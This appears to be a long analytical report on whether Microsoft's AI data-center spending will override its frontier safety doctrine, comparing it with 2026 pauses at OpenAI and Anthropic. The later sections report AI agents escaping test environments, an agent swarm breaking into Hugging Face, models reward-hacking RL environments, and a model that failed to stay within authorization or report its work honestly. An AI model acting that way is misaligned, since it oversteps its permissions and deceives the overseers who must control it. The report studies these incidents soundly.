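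The building is specific to AI chips but not to training. It can supply and cool about 140 kilowatts per rack, far more than ordinary servers need. In Atlanta, Microsoft also left out the backup generators and batteries that normally protect machines from a power cut, relying on an unusually dependable grid connection. It expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. After a power cut, a training run can resume from its last saved point, but a customer waiting for an answer would need another site to take over. Microsoft could arrange that more easily for AI models than for something like a bank's main database.

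Location matters less than it might seem. Dylan Patel asked Nadella why location would matter once AI agents work for hours before reporting back. Nadella answered that data laws and the need to keep storage close to the chips would still matter. Those constraints would rule out some foreign customers but leave most of the American market.

The table gives a rough judgment for each part.

| Part of the site | Best use without frontier training | Likely loss of value |
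|---|---|---|
| Chips and racks | Serving models | Small while chips are scarce |
| Network between racks | Smaller training jobs | Large |
| Private network between sites | Moving data and customers' work | Moderate |
| Building and cooling | Housing chips that serve models | Small for AI, large for ordinary cloud work |
| Location | Serving customers in the United States | Small |

The parts most specific to training cost much less than the chips, so the loss for the whole site is probably modest. At SemiAnalysis's ordinary rate of $12 billion per gigawatt per year, a 300-megawatt building would rent for $3.6 billion a year. If customers serving models paid 10 percent less than a developer training one, Microsoft would lose $360 million a year by switching, or 0.2 percent of its annual operating income at the September quarter's rate. If they paid 30 percent less, it would lose about $1.1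 billion, or 0.6 percent. Both discounts are hypothetical, but even the larger loss would be a weak reason to train a model that Microsoft considered dangerous.

The loss would be much greater if every developer stopped frontier training at once, because their machines would all enter the market for serving models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving. Moving all the research and training computing to serving would have multiplied OpenAI's serving capacity by three and a half. Developers rarely publish such breakdowns, and the proportions have probably changed a lot since, as both paid use and training runs have grown. If research and training still take a similar share, an industry-wide halt would cause a glut of serving capacity.

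Williamson also described specificity that comes from the customer, using the term "dedicated assets" for general-purpose capacity that a supplier adds to serve one large buyer. Other buyers could use it, but the supplier would have too much if the large one left. Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are for OpenAI, Wisconsin entirely so, though Microsoft also lists its own Superintelligence Team and Copilot assistants as users of the network. If they are right, Fairwater depends more on keeping OpenAI as a customer than on training models, and OpenAI could use the chips to run ChatGPT.

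### Ten times the capacity every two years

During the Atlanta tour, Guthrie said Microsoft had tried to multiply its training capacity by ten every 18 to 24 months. He said the new site would have ten times the capacity OpenAI had used to train GPT-5. These statements are the clearest sign that Microsoft planned Fairwater to support racing, at least as a supplier.

On the same tour, Nadella said Microsoft would use the site for training, then for generating data and for inference, which means running a finished model for customers. "It's not like it's going to be used only for one workload forever," he said.

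These statements fit together if each new site takes over the largest training runs and the older ones move to other work. At Guthrie's pace, a site would be the largest for only 18 to 24 months. Microsoft writes off its chips over up to six years, so they could spend two thirds or more of that time on other work. On this plan, existing sites don't need to train ever stronger models, but the next site is still built because someone is expected to train them.

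Generating data is only partly an alternative to training stronger models. Developers often use one model's output to train the next, so a site that produces training data may still contribute to the race. Practice varies, however, and MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, used no text written by language models in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of text, according to Microsoft AI (2026). Serving models to users is the clearer alternative, although the revenue may pay for more training.

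Microsoft's projected expansion is also too small to sustain the tenfold target for long. At a tenfold increase every two years, training capacity would grow a thousandfold in six years. The disputed projection that CNA reported would increase the power for specialized AI chips only about sixfold by 2032. To close the gap, chips would have to do about 160 times as much training per watt, or training would have to use a much larger share of the fleet. The projection leaves out rented capacity, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Either Microsoft expects the pace to slow well before 2032 or the projection is far too low.

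Suleyman expects a faster pace than Guthrie's target, at least for now. In June 2026, he predicted in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) that the computing used to train frontier models would grow another thousandfold in three years. Guthrie's target would produce an increase of 32 to 100 times over the same period. Suleyman's forecast covers the whole industry and is not a plan for Microsoft, but it suggests what he thinks a leading developer would have to keep up with.

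Nadella distinguishes research computing, which he would budget for like other research, from all other computing, which he thinks should follow demand. He called research computing "table stakes", the minimum for staying in the game, and suggested that it might grow by an order of magnitude in 16 months or two years. That is close to what racing means for a developer. But because Microsoft would pay for this computing as research, the pressure to expand it comes from wanting a leading laboratory, not from needing to use idle machines.

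Training OpenAI's models is research for OpenAI, but for Microsoft it is customer demand, which brings in rent like any other work. Microsoft could therefore follow demand exactly as Nadella recommends and still be racing as a supplier.

Research can also become a major expense if its budget grows fast enough. Suppose research takes a tenth of Microsoft's computing and grows tenfold every two years, while everything else doubles. Research would take 36 percent after two years and 74 percent after four. Long before then, Microsoft would need a great deal of revenue from better models to justify the spending. The premise would be much stronger in that case, but only because Microsoft had chosen to keep increasing research that quickly.

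### How much computing MAI uses

So far, MAI has trained its models on far fewer chips than a Fairwater holds. Nadella told Patel that MAI's first large text model, released in 2025, used around 15,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. MAI-Base-1, the model underlying MAI-Thinking-1, used 8,192 GB200s at one site, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, who thinks the site was probably in Arizona.

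MAI-Base-2 is much larger. MAI pre-trained it on 16,000 GB200s for 38 days in August and September 2026, according to a Brazilian report, Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion at a time, with different parts of the model active for different inputs. Microsoft says it beat the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) that the company compared it with in internal tests. Its later training was still unfinished when Microsoft announced it in October.

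Suleyman made a bolder claim to employees the same day. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, he said the new model was stronger than the pre-trained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing. Outsiders cannot check the comparison, which rests on private tests of how well the models predict patterns in data. It is also weak evidence about the finished products, which depend heavily on later training. But if the claim about computing is roughly right, it gives an idea of how much capacity a near-frontier model needs.

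The next table compares the three pre-training runs. According to Lockwood's notes, MAI-Base-1 had 51 hours of overhead and was productive 90 percent of the time, which implies a run of about 21 days. The figure for OpenAI's model is MAI-Base-2's multiplied by four.

| Pre-trained model | Chips and length of run | Chip-days | Time on a 150,000-chip Fairwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 for about 21 days | 174,000 | About 1 day |
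| MAI-Base-2 | 16,000 for 38 days | 608,000 | About 4 days |
| Model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, on Suleyman's claim | Not known | 2.4 million | About 16 days |

The last column assumes that training would be just as efficient on ten times as many chips, which is unlikely. Even so, a single pre-training run at today's scale would occupy a Fairwater for weeks at most. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, MAI-Base-2's run would have cost roughly $40 million at SemiAnalysis's ordinary rental rate, or $167 million at the highest rate it thought possible. The higher figure is less than half a percent of Microsoft's operating income for the September quarter.

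However, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training of models it released, according to Epoch AI. Later stages of training can also take a great deal of computing. Research could therefore use many times the capacity of a Fairwater site if a developer wanted to do enough of it.

MAI is small by Fairwater's standards, but its training runs are also growing quickly. MAI-Base-2 took about three and a half times as much computing as MAI-Base-1. At Guthrie's pace, that increase would take 10 to 13 months. MAI may have taken less time, since it released the earlier model in June and finished pre-training the later one by the end of September.

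Microsoft's motive for training stronger models seems to have little to do with filling data centers. Suleyman said in February that developing "superintelligence" was his division's main focus, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026). Ali Farhadi, who leads the Superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency to Foley in *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology ends in 2032, and because Microsoft sells AI products, it would want its own models by then even if it rented every machine.

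### Whether customers need the newest models

Switching Fairwater to serving models would not help Microsoft much if customers would pay only for ever better ones. Microsoft's total cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 was more than $214 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *Microsoft's AI buildout*. Nearly 90 percent of that, about $190 billion, came from customers that do not build frontier models. Much of this revenue does not depend on AI, since it includes office software and ordinary computing. It is less clear whether the part that does depend on AI could keep growing with existing or cheaper models.

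Coding tools provide the best evidence that customers want the strongest models. Dylan Patel told Nadella that annual revenue from AI coding tools had grown from about $500 million to between $5 billion and $6 billion during 2025, while Microsoft's share had fallen from nearly all of it to less than a quarter. OpenAI's sales rose sharply once it had a coding model about as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic's profit margin on running its models rose from well below 40 percent to more than 60 percent even as free alternatives multiplied, so buyers with demanding work were evidently paying more for better models.

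Microsoft is betting that many other buyers will not. In November 2026 it released seven inexpensive models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) says that one of them, MAI Code 2, achieves 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price. Microsoft chose these comparisons, and the last few points of quality may matter a great deal on a hard task. For everyday work, Nadella said in July that an MAI model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at much lower cost, according to Exame.

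Microsoft's software can also choose among models without the customer noticing. GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, has an automatic setting that picks a model for each task. "Every model is replaceable," Nadella told investors in July. If that is right, Microsoft can keep its machines busy with whichever model is good enough, even if it isn't the newest.

Microsoft's own chips support the same conclusion. Maia 200, which Microsoft designed for serving models, offers 30 percent better performance per dollar than its existing hardware, according to company figures in NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*. Microsoft first used it for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and for generating data. Because these chips are specialized for serving, they would be a poor choice for a frontier training run. They give Microsoft a reason to build its own models, since Nadella said that a company with its own chips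 has to create demand for them or subsidize it, but those models could be small and cheap.

Cheap models still have to improve. MAI launched seven models in June and another seven in November, and it compared the later ones with rivals' latest releases. A cheap model that comes close to the frontier today will compare much worse in a year if the frontier keeps moving. Microsoft therefore needs better models partly because its competitors will have them, which is different from needing them to make its data centers pay for themselves. If all the leading developers slowed down together, customers would have no better models to switch to, and the competitive pressure would ease.

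A better argument for the premise starts from efficiency. Nadella said that software improvements had increased the output per dollar and per watt of a given family of GPT models by 5 or 10 times, and in some cases perhaps 40. If each rack can do five times as much work, customers have to buy five times as much work to keep the same racks busy. More capable models are an obvious way to create that demand, because customers can use them for new kinds of work. Without them, Microsoft would have to rely on lower prices and wider use.

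Nadella thinks wider use of AI can bring a lot of growth. When Microsoft moved Office customers to the cloud, he recalled, it feared that the cost of running servers would make the business less profitable. Instead the market grew enormously, partly because customers in India who had bought few servers could rent a fraction of one. He also expects AI to spread through the economy over 20 or 25 years, because companies have to reorganize their work before they benefit much. If so, Microsoft could have years of growth ahead from models that already exist. Nadella has an interest in this view, since Microsoft sells infrastructure and software used with many companies' models, but the current shortage of capacity is consistent with it.

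Nadella conceded one case in which it would fail. Dwarkesh Patel described a future model that learns on the job, with copies working throughout the economy and pooling what they learn. Nadella agreed that if one such model were the most widely used and saw all the data, it would be "game set match" and the others would have to "shut shop", but he doubted that one model could win in every industry and country. If he is wrong, a company with only second-best models might lose much of its AI business, and Microsoft would have a strong reason to race as a developer or to stay close to whoever was winning.

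### Which capacity depends on frontier training

About 10 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity are not centered on AI chips, so they would earn roughly the same if frontier training stopped. If SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg's sources measure power in the same way, the GPU buildings in Wisconsin and Atlanta make up about 0.6 of the other 2 gigawatts, or about 5 percent of the total. They would keep most of their value if Microsoft used them to serve models instead. Microsoft therefore does not need to train ever stronger models to use most of the capacity it already has.

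Two smaller parts of Microsoft's data-center business depend more heavily on frontier training. The networks that let whole sites work on one model would lose much of their value without very large training runs, although Microsoft has already paid for the networks in operation. Developers who rent machines to train frontier models would have no reason to renew those contracts if they gave up frontier training. Microsoft would find other customers for some of that capacity, and how much would depend on whether the whole industry had stopped frontier training.

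The premise is strongest for sites that Microsoft has not yet built. Nobody would need a site with ten times Fairwater's training capacity except to train a larger model, so building one would be a decision to keep racing, at least as a supplier. The second Wisconsin data center is an intermediate case. Microsoft has committed money to the building, but it will not open until 2028, and Nadella expects the next generations of chips to need different power and cooling. Microsoft may still be able to choose whether to equip it for one enormous training run or for thousands of smaller jobs.

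## What Microsoft's safety doctrine would require it to stop

The last premise of the lock-in argument is that the pressure to sell computing power would override Microsoft's safety doctrine. That can happen only if the doctrine forbids something the spending encourages. Microsoft has set out its doctrine in a company policy, an essay, a draft code of conduct and several interviews, but only the policy includes a procedure for stopping a model.

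### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's safety policy is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which grew out of a voluntary commitment it made with 15 other AI developers in May 2024. Microsoft checks its most advanced models for abilities that could pose large-scale threats to national security or public safety, and rates each ability as a low, medium, high or critical risk. It must add safeguards that bring any high or critical rating down to medium or low before it may release the model. If it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can. Microsoft repeated the promise in its 2025 submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which AI companies publicly describe their safety practices.

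The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), still includes the promise and tracks five abilities instead of three. The table paraphrases the two upper risk levels.

| Ability | High risk | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives real help to an expert building a new kind of weapon, or to someone with moderate training building a known one | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person |
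| Cyberattacks | Helps attackers of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks | Helps an unskilled attacker exploit major weaknesses, or an expert team defeat well-defended targets |
| Autonomy | Completes tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labor cost |
| Loss of control | No threshold yet | No threshold yet |
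| Harmful manipulation | No threshold yet | No threshold yet |

Loss of control is the danger Suleyman talks about most. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut it down. Microsoft has not decided how much of this ability would stop it from releasing a model, and is still researching how to test for it. The promise to pause could still apply, because it covers any risk that Microsoft identifies while using the framework. But without a threshold, executives would have to decide case by case what is too dangerous, and commercial pressure can more easily influence such decisions.

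Microsoft's doctrine sets thresholds for autonomy, but they are hard to reconcile with its business. A model that knows how to make a weapon can refuse to help with that and still be useful for everything else, but a coding model rated high for autonomy gets that rating from the same ability that customers pay for. Microsoft might make the model stop for human approval and then rate it medium, the level for models that need people to correct their more complicated errors. Microsoft itself would judge whether that lowers the risk.

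Microsoft may also consider how much a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models. This is reasonable, since holding back a model protects few people if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. But rivals' releases can then lower the rating of Microsoft's own models. Because MAI aims to trail the leaders, its models will usually arrive after something similar, so Microsoft might approve a model it would have held back had it been the first of its kind.

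The executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on a release. They must find that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft does not name them in the framework, so it is unclear whether Suleyman is one of them. Internal experts, who must be independent of the model's developers, decide whether to involve outside evaluators. The board oversees the policy, but nobody outside Microsoft can order a pause under it.

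Microsoft loosened some rules in the 2026 revision while adding the two new risks. It used to check any model that it expected to have frontier abilities, or that took more than 10^26 calculations to pre-train. It now checks models covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the European Union's and California's, so legislators partly determine which models it tests. It also used to repeat its full assessment of a released model at least every six months. It now does so only when the model's risk changes materially, although it still does a simpler screening twice a year. Microsoft said the changes brought the framework into line with regulation and industry standards. The changes coincided with a large rise in its spending, but that is weak evidence that the spending caused them.

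### Avoiding harm first

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) said MAI's new Superintelligence Team would build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy, such as one for medical diagnosis. These would be narrower than superintelligence, which he used to mean AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and said MAI would put people first and speed up innovation, "but in that order", meaning "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating."

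The essay rules out a superintelligence built "at any cost, with no limits", but it doesn't specify how much risk MAI must remove before it may accelerate. Suleyman asked who would judge whether people were about to lose control, but did not answer. He expected his approach to be a competitive disadvantage, acknowledging that developers of less safe systems might move faster. He mentioned computing capacity mainly to attract recruits, telling them that MAI had "an exciting roadmap of compute."

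In December 2025 he said Microsoft would walk away from any AI system that showed signs of becoming uncontrollable, according to the Indian news site LatestLY. This comes closer to a rule than the earlier commitment because it names an event that would end a project, but Microsoft would still decide what counts as a sign.

### Coordination with other laboratories

By September 2026 Suleyman was talking about the whole industry. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called this "a warning shot" and told Reuters that it was "clearly now time to coordinate among the labs", in an interview The Indian Express published as *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Asked about the pace of development, he said it was a good time for everybody to "take a breath."

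The coordination Suleyman proposed was modest. He told Fortune that it "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Disclosure might lead to limits later, but it does not require anyone to stop. He also pointed out practical obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies, such as finding a neutral third party, and declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact.

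Nadella took a similar position that week, saying that advanced AI must remain under human control and calling for broader access to it (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Broader access would bring more work to Microsoft's data centers, so that part of the doctrine is consistent with the spending.

MAI did not visibly slow down afterward. It finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 that month and released seven models in November. This is consistent with Suleyman's position, since he asked laboratories to act together and did not offer to slow down alone. But it also means Microsoft has not yet given anything up by calling for coordination.

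The six companies that signed an accord at the White House on 29 September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. Microsoft did not sign, though it may not have been asked. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but it covers outside auditors, whose use Microsoft's framework leaves to the company's discretion. OpenAI has therefore publicly accepted outside audits that Microsoft has not.

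### The code of conduct for Microsoft's models

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a draft code for the division's own models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. The Absolute Constraints forbid a model to help with weapons, offensive cyberattacks, mass surveillance of civilians and other serious harms. Under the Human Control Requirements, a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, stay within its authorized task, and never hide its actions from auditors or gain extra access. Customers can adjust much of a model's behavior but cannot switch off either set of rules.

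A model should fail a task it cannot finish without breaking a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. That requirement covers a model at work, but does not settle whether Microsoft must abandon a model that breaks the rules in testing or may keep training it until it complies. The executives who approve releases under the framework would presumably decide.

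The code also came too late to affect any model Microsoft released in 2026. Microsoft has not trained its current models on it and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

From 2027 the code might help fill the gap in the framework, since Microsoft can test whether models obey shutdown commands. Its first set of evaluations covers 15 behaviors, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report. In one scenario, the model has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the steps it has completed. But the published examples are artificial conversations that Microsoft generated with MAI-Thinking-1. A model that answers correctly in a conversation may behave differently when it has real access to a computer system.

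InfoCom also reported that Microsoft would accept some loss of generality, autonomy or capability in return for control. This could be expensive, because customers increasingly pay for agents that work for long periods without help. But Microsoft would not necessarily lose those customers, because they could run OpenAI or Anthropic models on Azure, which would keep its data centers in use.

### When a developer "can't align" a system

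Suleyman went further in an interview with Axios at the end of November 2026. "If we can't align it we should not build it", he said, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) presented this as advice to the whole industry. The Russian news agency Prime reported that Suleyman also said development should slow down, and that developers should stop completely if they could not keep their systems under control.

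How much this forbids depends on whether a company must show that it can align a system before building it, or must stop only once a system has proved uncontrollable. A year earlier, Suleyman had written that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how developers could guarantee that a superintelligence was safe. By his own account, then, the first standard would mean that nobody should be building superintelligence now. Under the second, work can continue until something goes wrong, when it may be too late to stop safely.

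Microsoft's more specific commitments take effect only when there is evidence of danger. The framework's pause begins when Microsoft identifies a risk, and the December 2025 promise applies when a system shows signs of becoming uncontrollable. Both allow work to continue while nobody knows whether a system is safe.

Suleyman proposes building narrower systems, which he thinks will be easier to contain. A model for medical diagnosis fits that description, but MAI-Base-2 fits it less well, since he compared it with the general-purpose model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-Base-2 is still far from superintelligence, so training it does not break his promise. But the promise would be easier to check if he had said how general a system could be before MAI had to stop.

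### Why the doctrine and the spending seldom meet

None of these texts limits what Microsoft may spend on data centers. They differ in what would make Microsoft stop, who would decide and whose models they cover.

| Text | What would prompt a stop | Who decides | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Governance Framework | A risk Microsoft cannot reduce enough | Executives responsible for AI governance | Microsoft's own, and others' that it heavily retrains |
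| Suleyman's essay, November 2025 | A superintelligence without limits | Left open | MAI's |
| Suleyman's promise, December 2025 | Signs that a system is becoming uncontrollable | Not stated | Microsoft's |
| Call for coordination, September 2026 | Nothing yet, since it asks for disclosure | Third parties would assess | All leading developers' |
| Draft code of conduct | A model breaking a rule | Microsoft | MAI's, from 2027 |
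| Axios interview, late 2026 | Failure to align or control a system | Not stated | All developers' |

Under the framework, Microsoft first screens a model during pre-training, after it has paid for the building, the chips and the power. The second Wisconsin data center will not open until 2028, so any model trained there will first be screened years after Microsoft decided to build. Microsoft could instead approve each new training site only if it knew how to control the models the site was meant for, but its published doctrine does not require this.

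Different people also appear to make decisions about data-center spending and about models. Hood forecasts capital spending and Nadella explains the choice of sites, while the executives responsible for AI governance approve models. Suleyman can presumably argue for more or less computing, but his division receives a share of the chips the company buys. He could keep his promise about MAI's models without changing the construction plan.

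Obeying the doctrine would be cheap for MAI. If the framework required MAI to stop training for three months and leave idle as many chips as it used for MAI-Base-2, Microsoft would forgo between $96 million at SemiAnalysis's ordinary rental rate and $400 million at its highest, or 0.2 to 0.9 percent of operating income for the September quarter. A delayed product might cost more in lost sales, but Microsoft could offer customers another company's model in the meantime.

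Refusing OpenAI would cost Microsoft far more, and the doctrine covers its dealings with OpenAI least. If Microsoft resells an OpenAI model without heavily retraining it, Microsoft's general AI rules apply, but the framework's tests for dangerous abilities do not. The framework also does not cover a developer that rents Microsoft's machines to train its own model.

Microsoft once had more say over OpenAI's releases. In 2021 the companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft says reviewed several frontier models before release, including GPT-4. They also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). But Microsoft (2023) promised to arrange testing by outside experts only for powerful models it trained itself. For OpenAI's models, it would refer customers to OpenAI's own results. The 2026 framework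 does not mention the joint board. Even when it was active, the board reviewed the release of models, not the supply of computing power to train them.

### What Microsoft has held back

Microsoft has refused business and withheld technology for stated ethical or safety reasons, although none of the clear cases involves a frontier language model. In 2019 Smith said the company had declined to sell facial recognition to a California law enforcement agency because the software was likely to misidentify women and minorities more often. In 2024 Microsoft's researchers said they had no plans to release VALL-E 2, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, because people could use it for impersonation. Microsoft also cut off some services to the Israeli military unit in 2025.

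These cases are weak evidence of how Microsoft would behave if large sums were at stake. VALL-E 2 was a research project, and Microsoft has since sold other speech models, including MAI-Voice-2.

Microsoft has also bypassed a safety review. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the company had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the joint board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later. The tests were small, but the review existed to catch problems before the public used a model.

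Microsoft does not appear to have announced a pause under the framework. MAI may not yet have built a model dangerous enough to need one, which is plausible for a laboratory that trails the frontier. Microsoft could also have rated its models too leniently, or delayed some without announcing it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company strengthened its pre-release reviews, which could cause such delays.

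### Three meanings of "regardless"

The claim that Microsoft will race regardless of its doctrine could mean that no doctrine could change its conduct. A single costly safety stop would disprove this. The small refusals already disprove it as a claim about every product and every sum, so its defenders would have to limit it to large ones. The best support would be a case in which Microsoft rated a model too dangerous and released it anyway, or changed its thresholds just before a valuable model would have failed them. The test in India shows that Microsoft has ignored a review, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the spending, because Microsoft ran it before most of the current expansion.

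A more cautious claim is that the spending makes a safety stop less likely, which could be true even if Microsoft usually stopped. Suppose, using invented figures, that Microsoft would act on 80 percent of serious warnings without the spending and 60 percent with it. A single stop would be only a third more likely without the spending, so it would be weak evidence. Ten warnings would provide stronger evidence, because Microsoft would have a 68 percent chance of acting on at least eight without the spending and a 17 percent chance with it. A few public cases therefore cannot settle the matter. Comparing companies that faced similar dangers with very different amounts of money at stake would provide better evidence.

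The weakest version of the claim is that Microsoft's spending gives it a reason to continue and its doctrine gives it a reason to stop. This is plausible because idle machines cost money and breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But these reasons don't commit Microsoft to racing, since it could still follow the doctrine whenever the danger was serious. To learn which reason is stronger, outsiders would need to know who rates the models, whether those people answer to the executives who sell the models, and whether Microsoft has ever accepted a large loss after a bad test result.

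TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* quotes Suleyman calling safety and alignment "the only thing that matters", even as Microsoft keeps investing in more capable AI. The investment is in tension with the doctrine but doesn't yet contradict it, because the doctrine permits such spending. The two would directly conflict only if Microsoft's own reviewers judged a model unsafe and that model was worth a great deal of money. Microsoft has not publicly had to choose what to do with such a model.

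## Heavily committed developers that paused work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to choose publicly between speed and safety several times in 2026. Both have committed to spend far more on computing than Microsoft has, relative to what they earn. If spending commitments override safety anywhere, one would expect it at these two companies.

Anthropic's commitments are better documented because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing (Mint, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, 2026). That equals more than 13 years of revenue at the pace of the September quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Microsoft's $743.8 billion equals a little over two years of its own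 revenue. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

Some of that total may not be binding. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters used an earlier confidential draft to report at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, about 80 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe whether or not it used the capacity. Even the binding part, about $414 billion, is six years of revenue.

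OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. Press reports in 2026 put its planned spending on computing through 2030 at between $750 billion and $856 billion. Much of that is not committed, although OpenAI has signed large contracts, including the one with Microsoft.

### What stopped and what carried on

Most of the 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got out of test or training environments and reached outside computer systems. Developers mainly paused reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. RL carries a risk that pre-training does not, because the model takes actions, often with tools and sometimes with network access.

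OpenAI said in August that it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It had also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them one at a time. It delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was still holding back some experimental runs (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

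OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to sell GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, then released the model on 3 September. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

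The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and barred internet access during training. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found flaws in its internal systems. They said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

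In late September OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or telling users what work it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Anthropic started earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April it froze all changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults, such as letting a model earn rewards by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. In the summer, after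 its own models had reached outside systems, Anthropic stopped training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still waiting for review.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next-generation model, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay in January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 further employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

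The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new frontier model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This may be the same delay that Anthropic announced in November. If so, Anthropic chose it before its shares began trading, and the announcement mainly extended or explained it.

There is much less evidence about Meta. The Indian news site ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta announced higher capital spending the following month. Without the length or cost of the delay, this case adds little to the test.

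| Developer | What stopped | How long | What carried on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Other research and sales | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and evaluations | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Training in higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Other training and sales | Anthropic |
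| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Sales of released models | ANI |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Abandoned | Work on a successor | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next-generation model | At least six weeks | Sales of released models | Nolan |

### What the pauses cost

Neither company has put a dollar figure on its pauses. OpenAI said only that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." The only number it gave was that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Over a year, that equals the computing used in about ten weeks of that work. If OpenAI keeps the monitoring in place, it will probably cost more than the two-week pause did.

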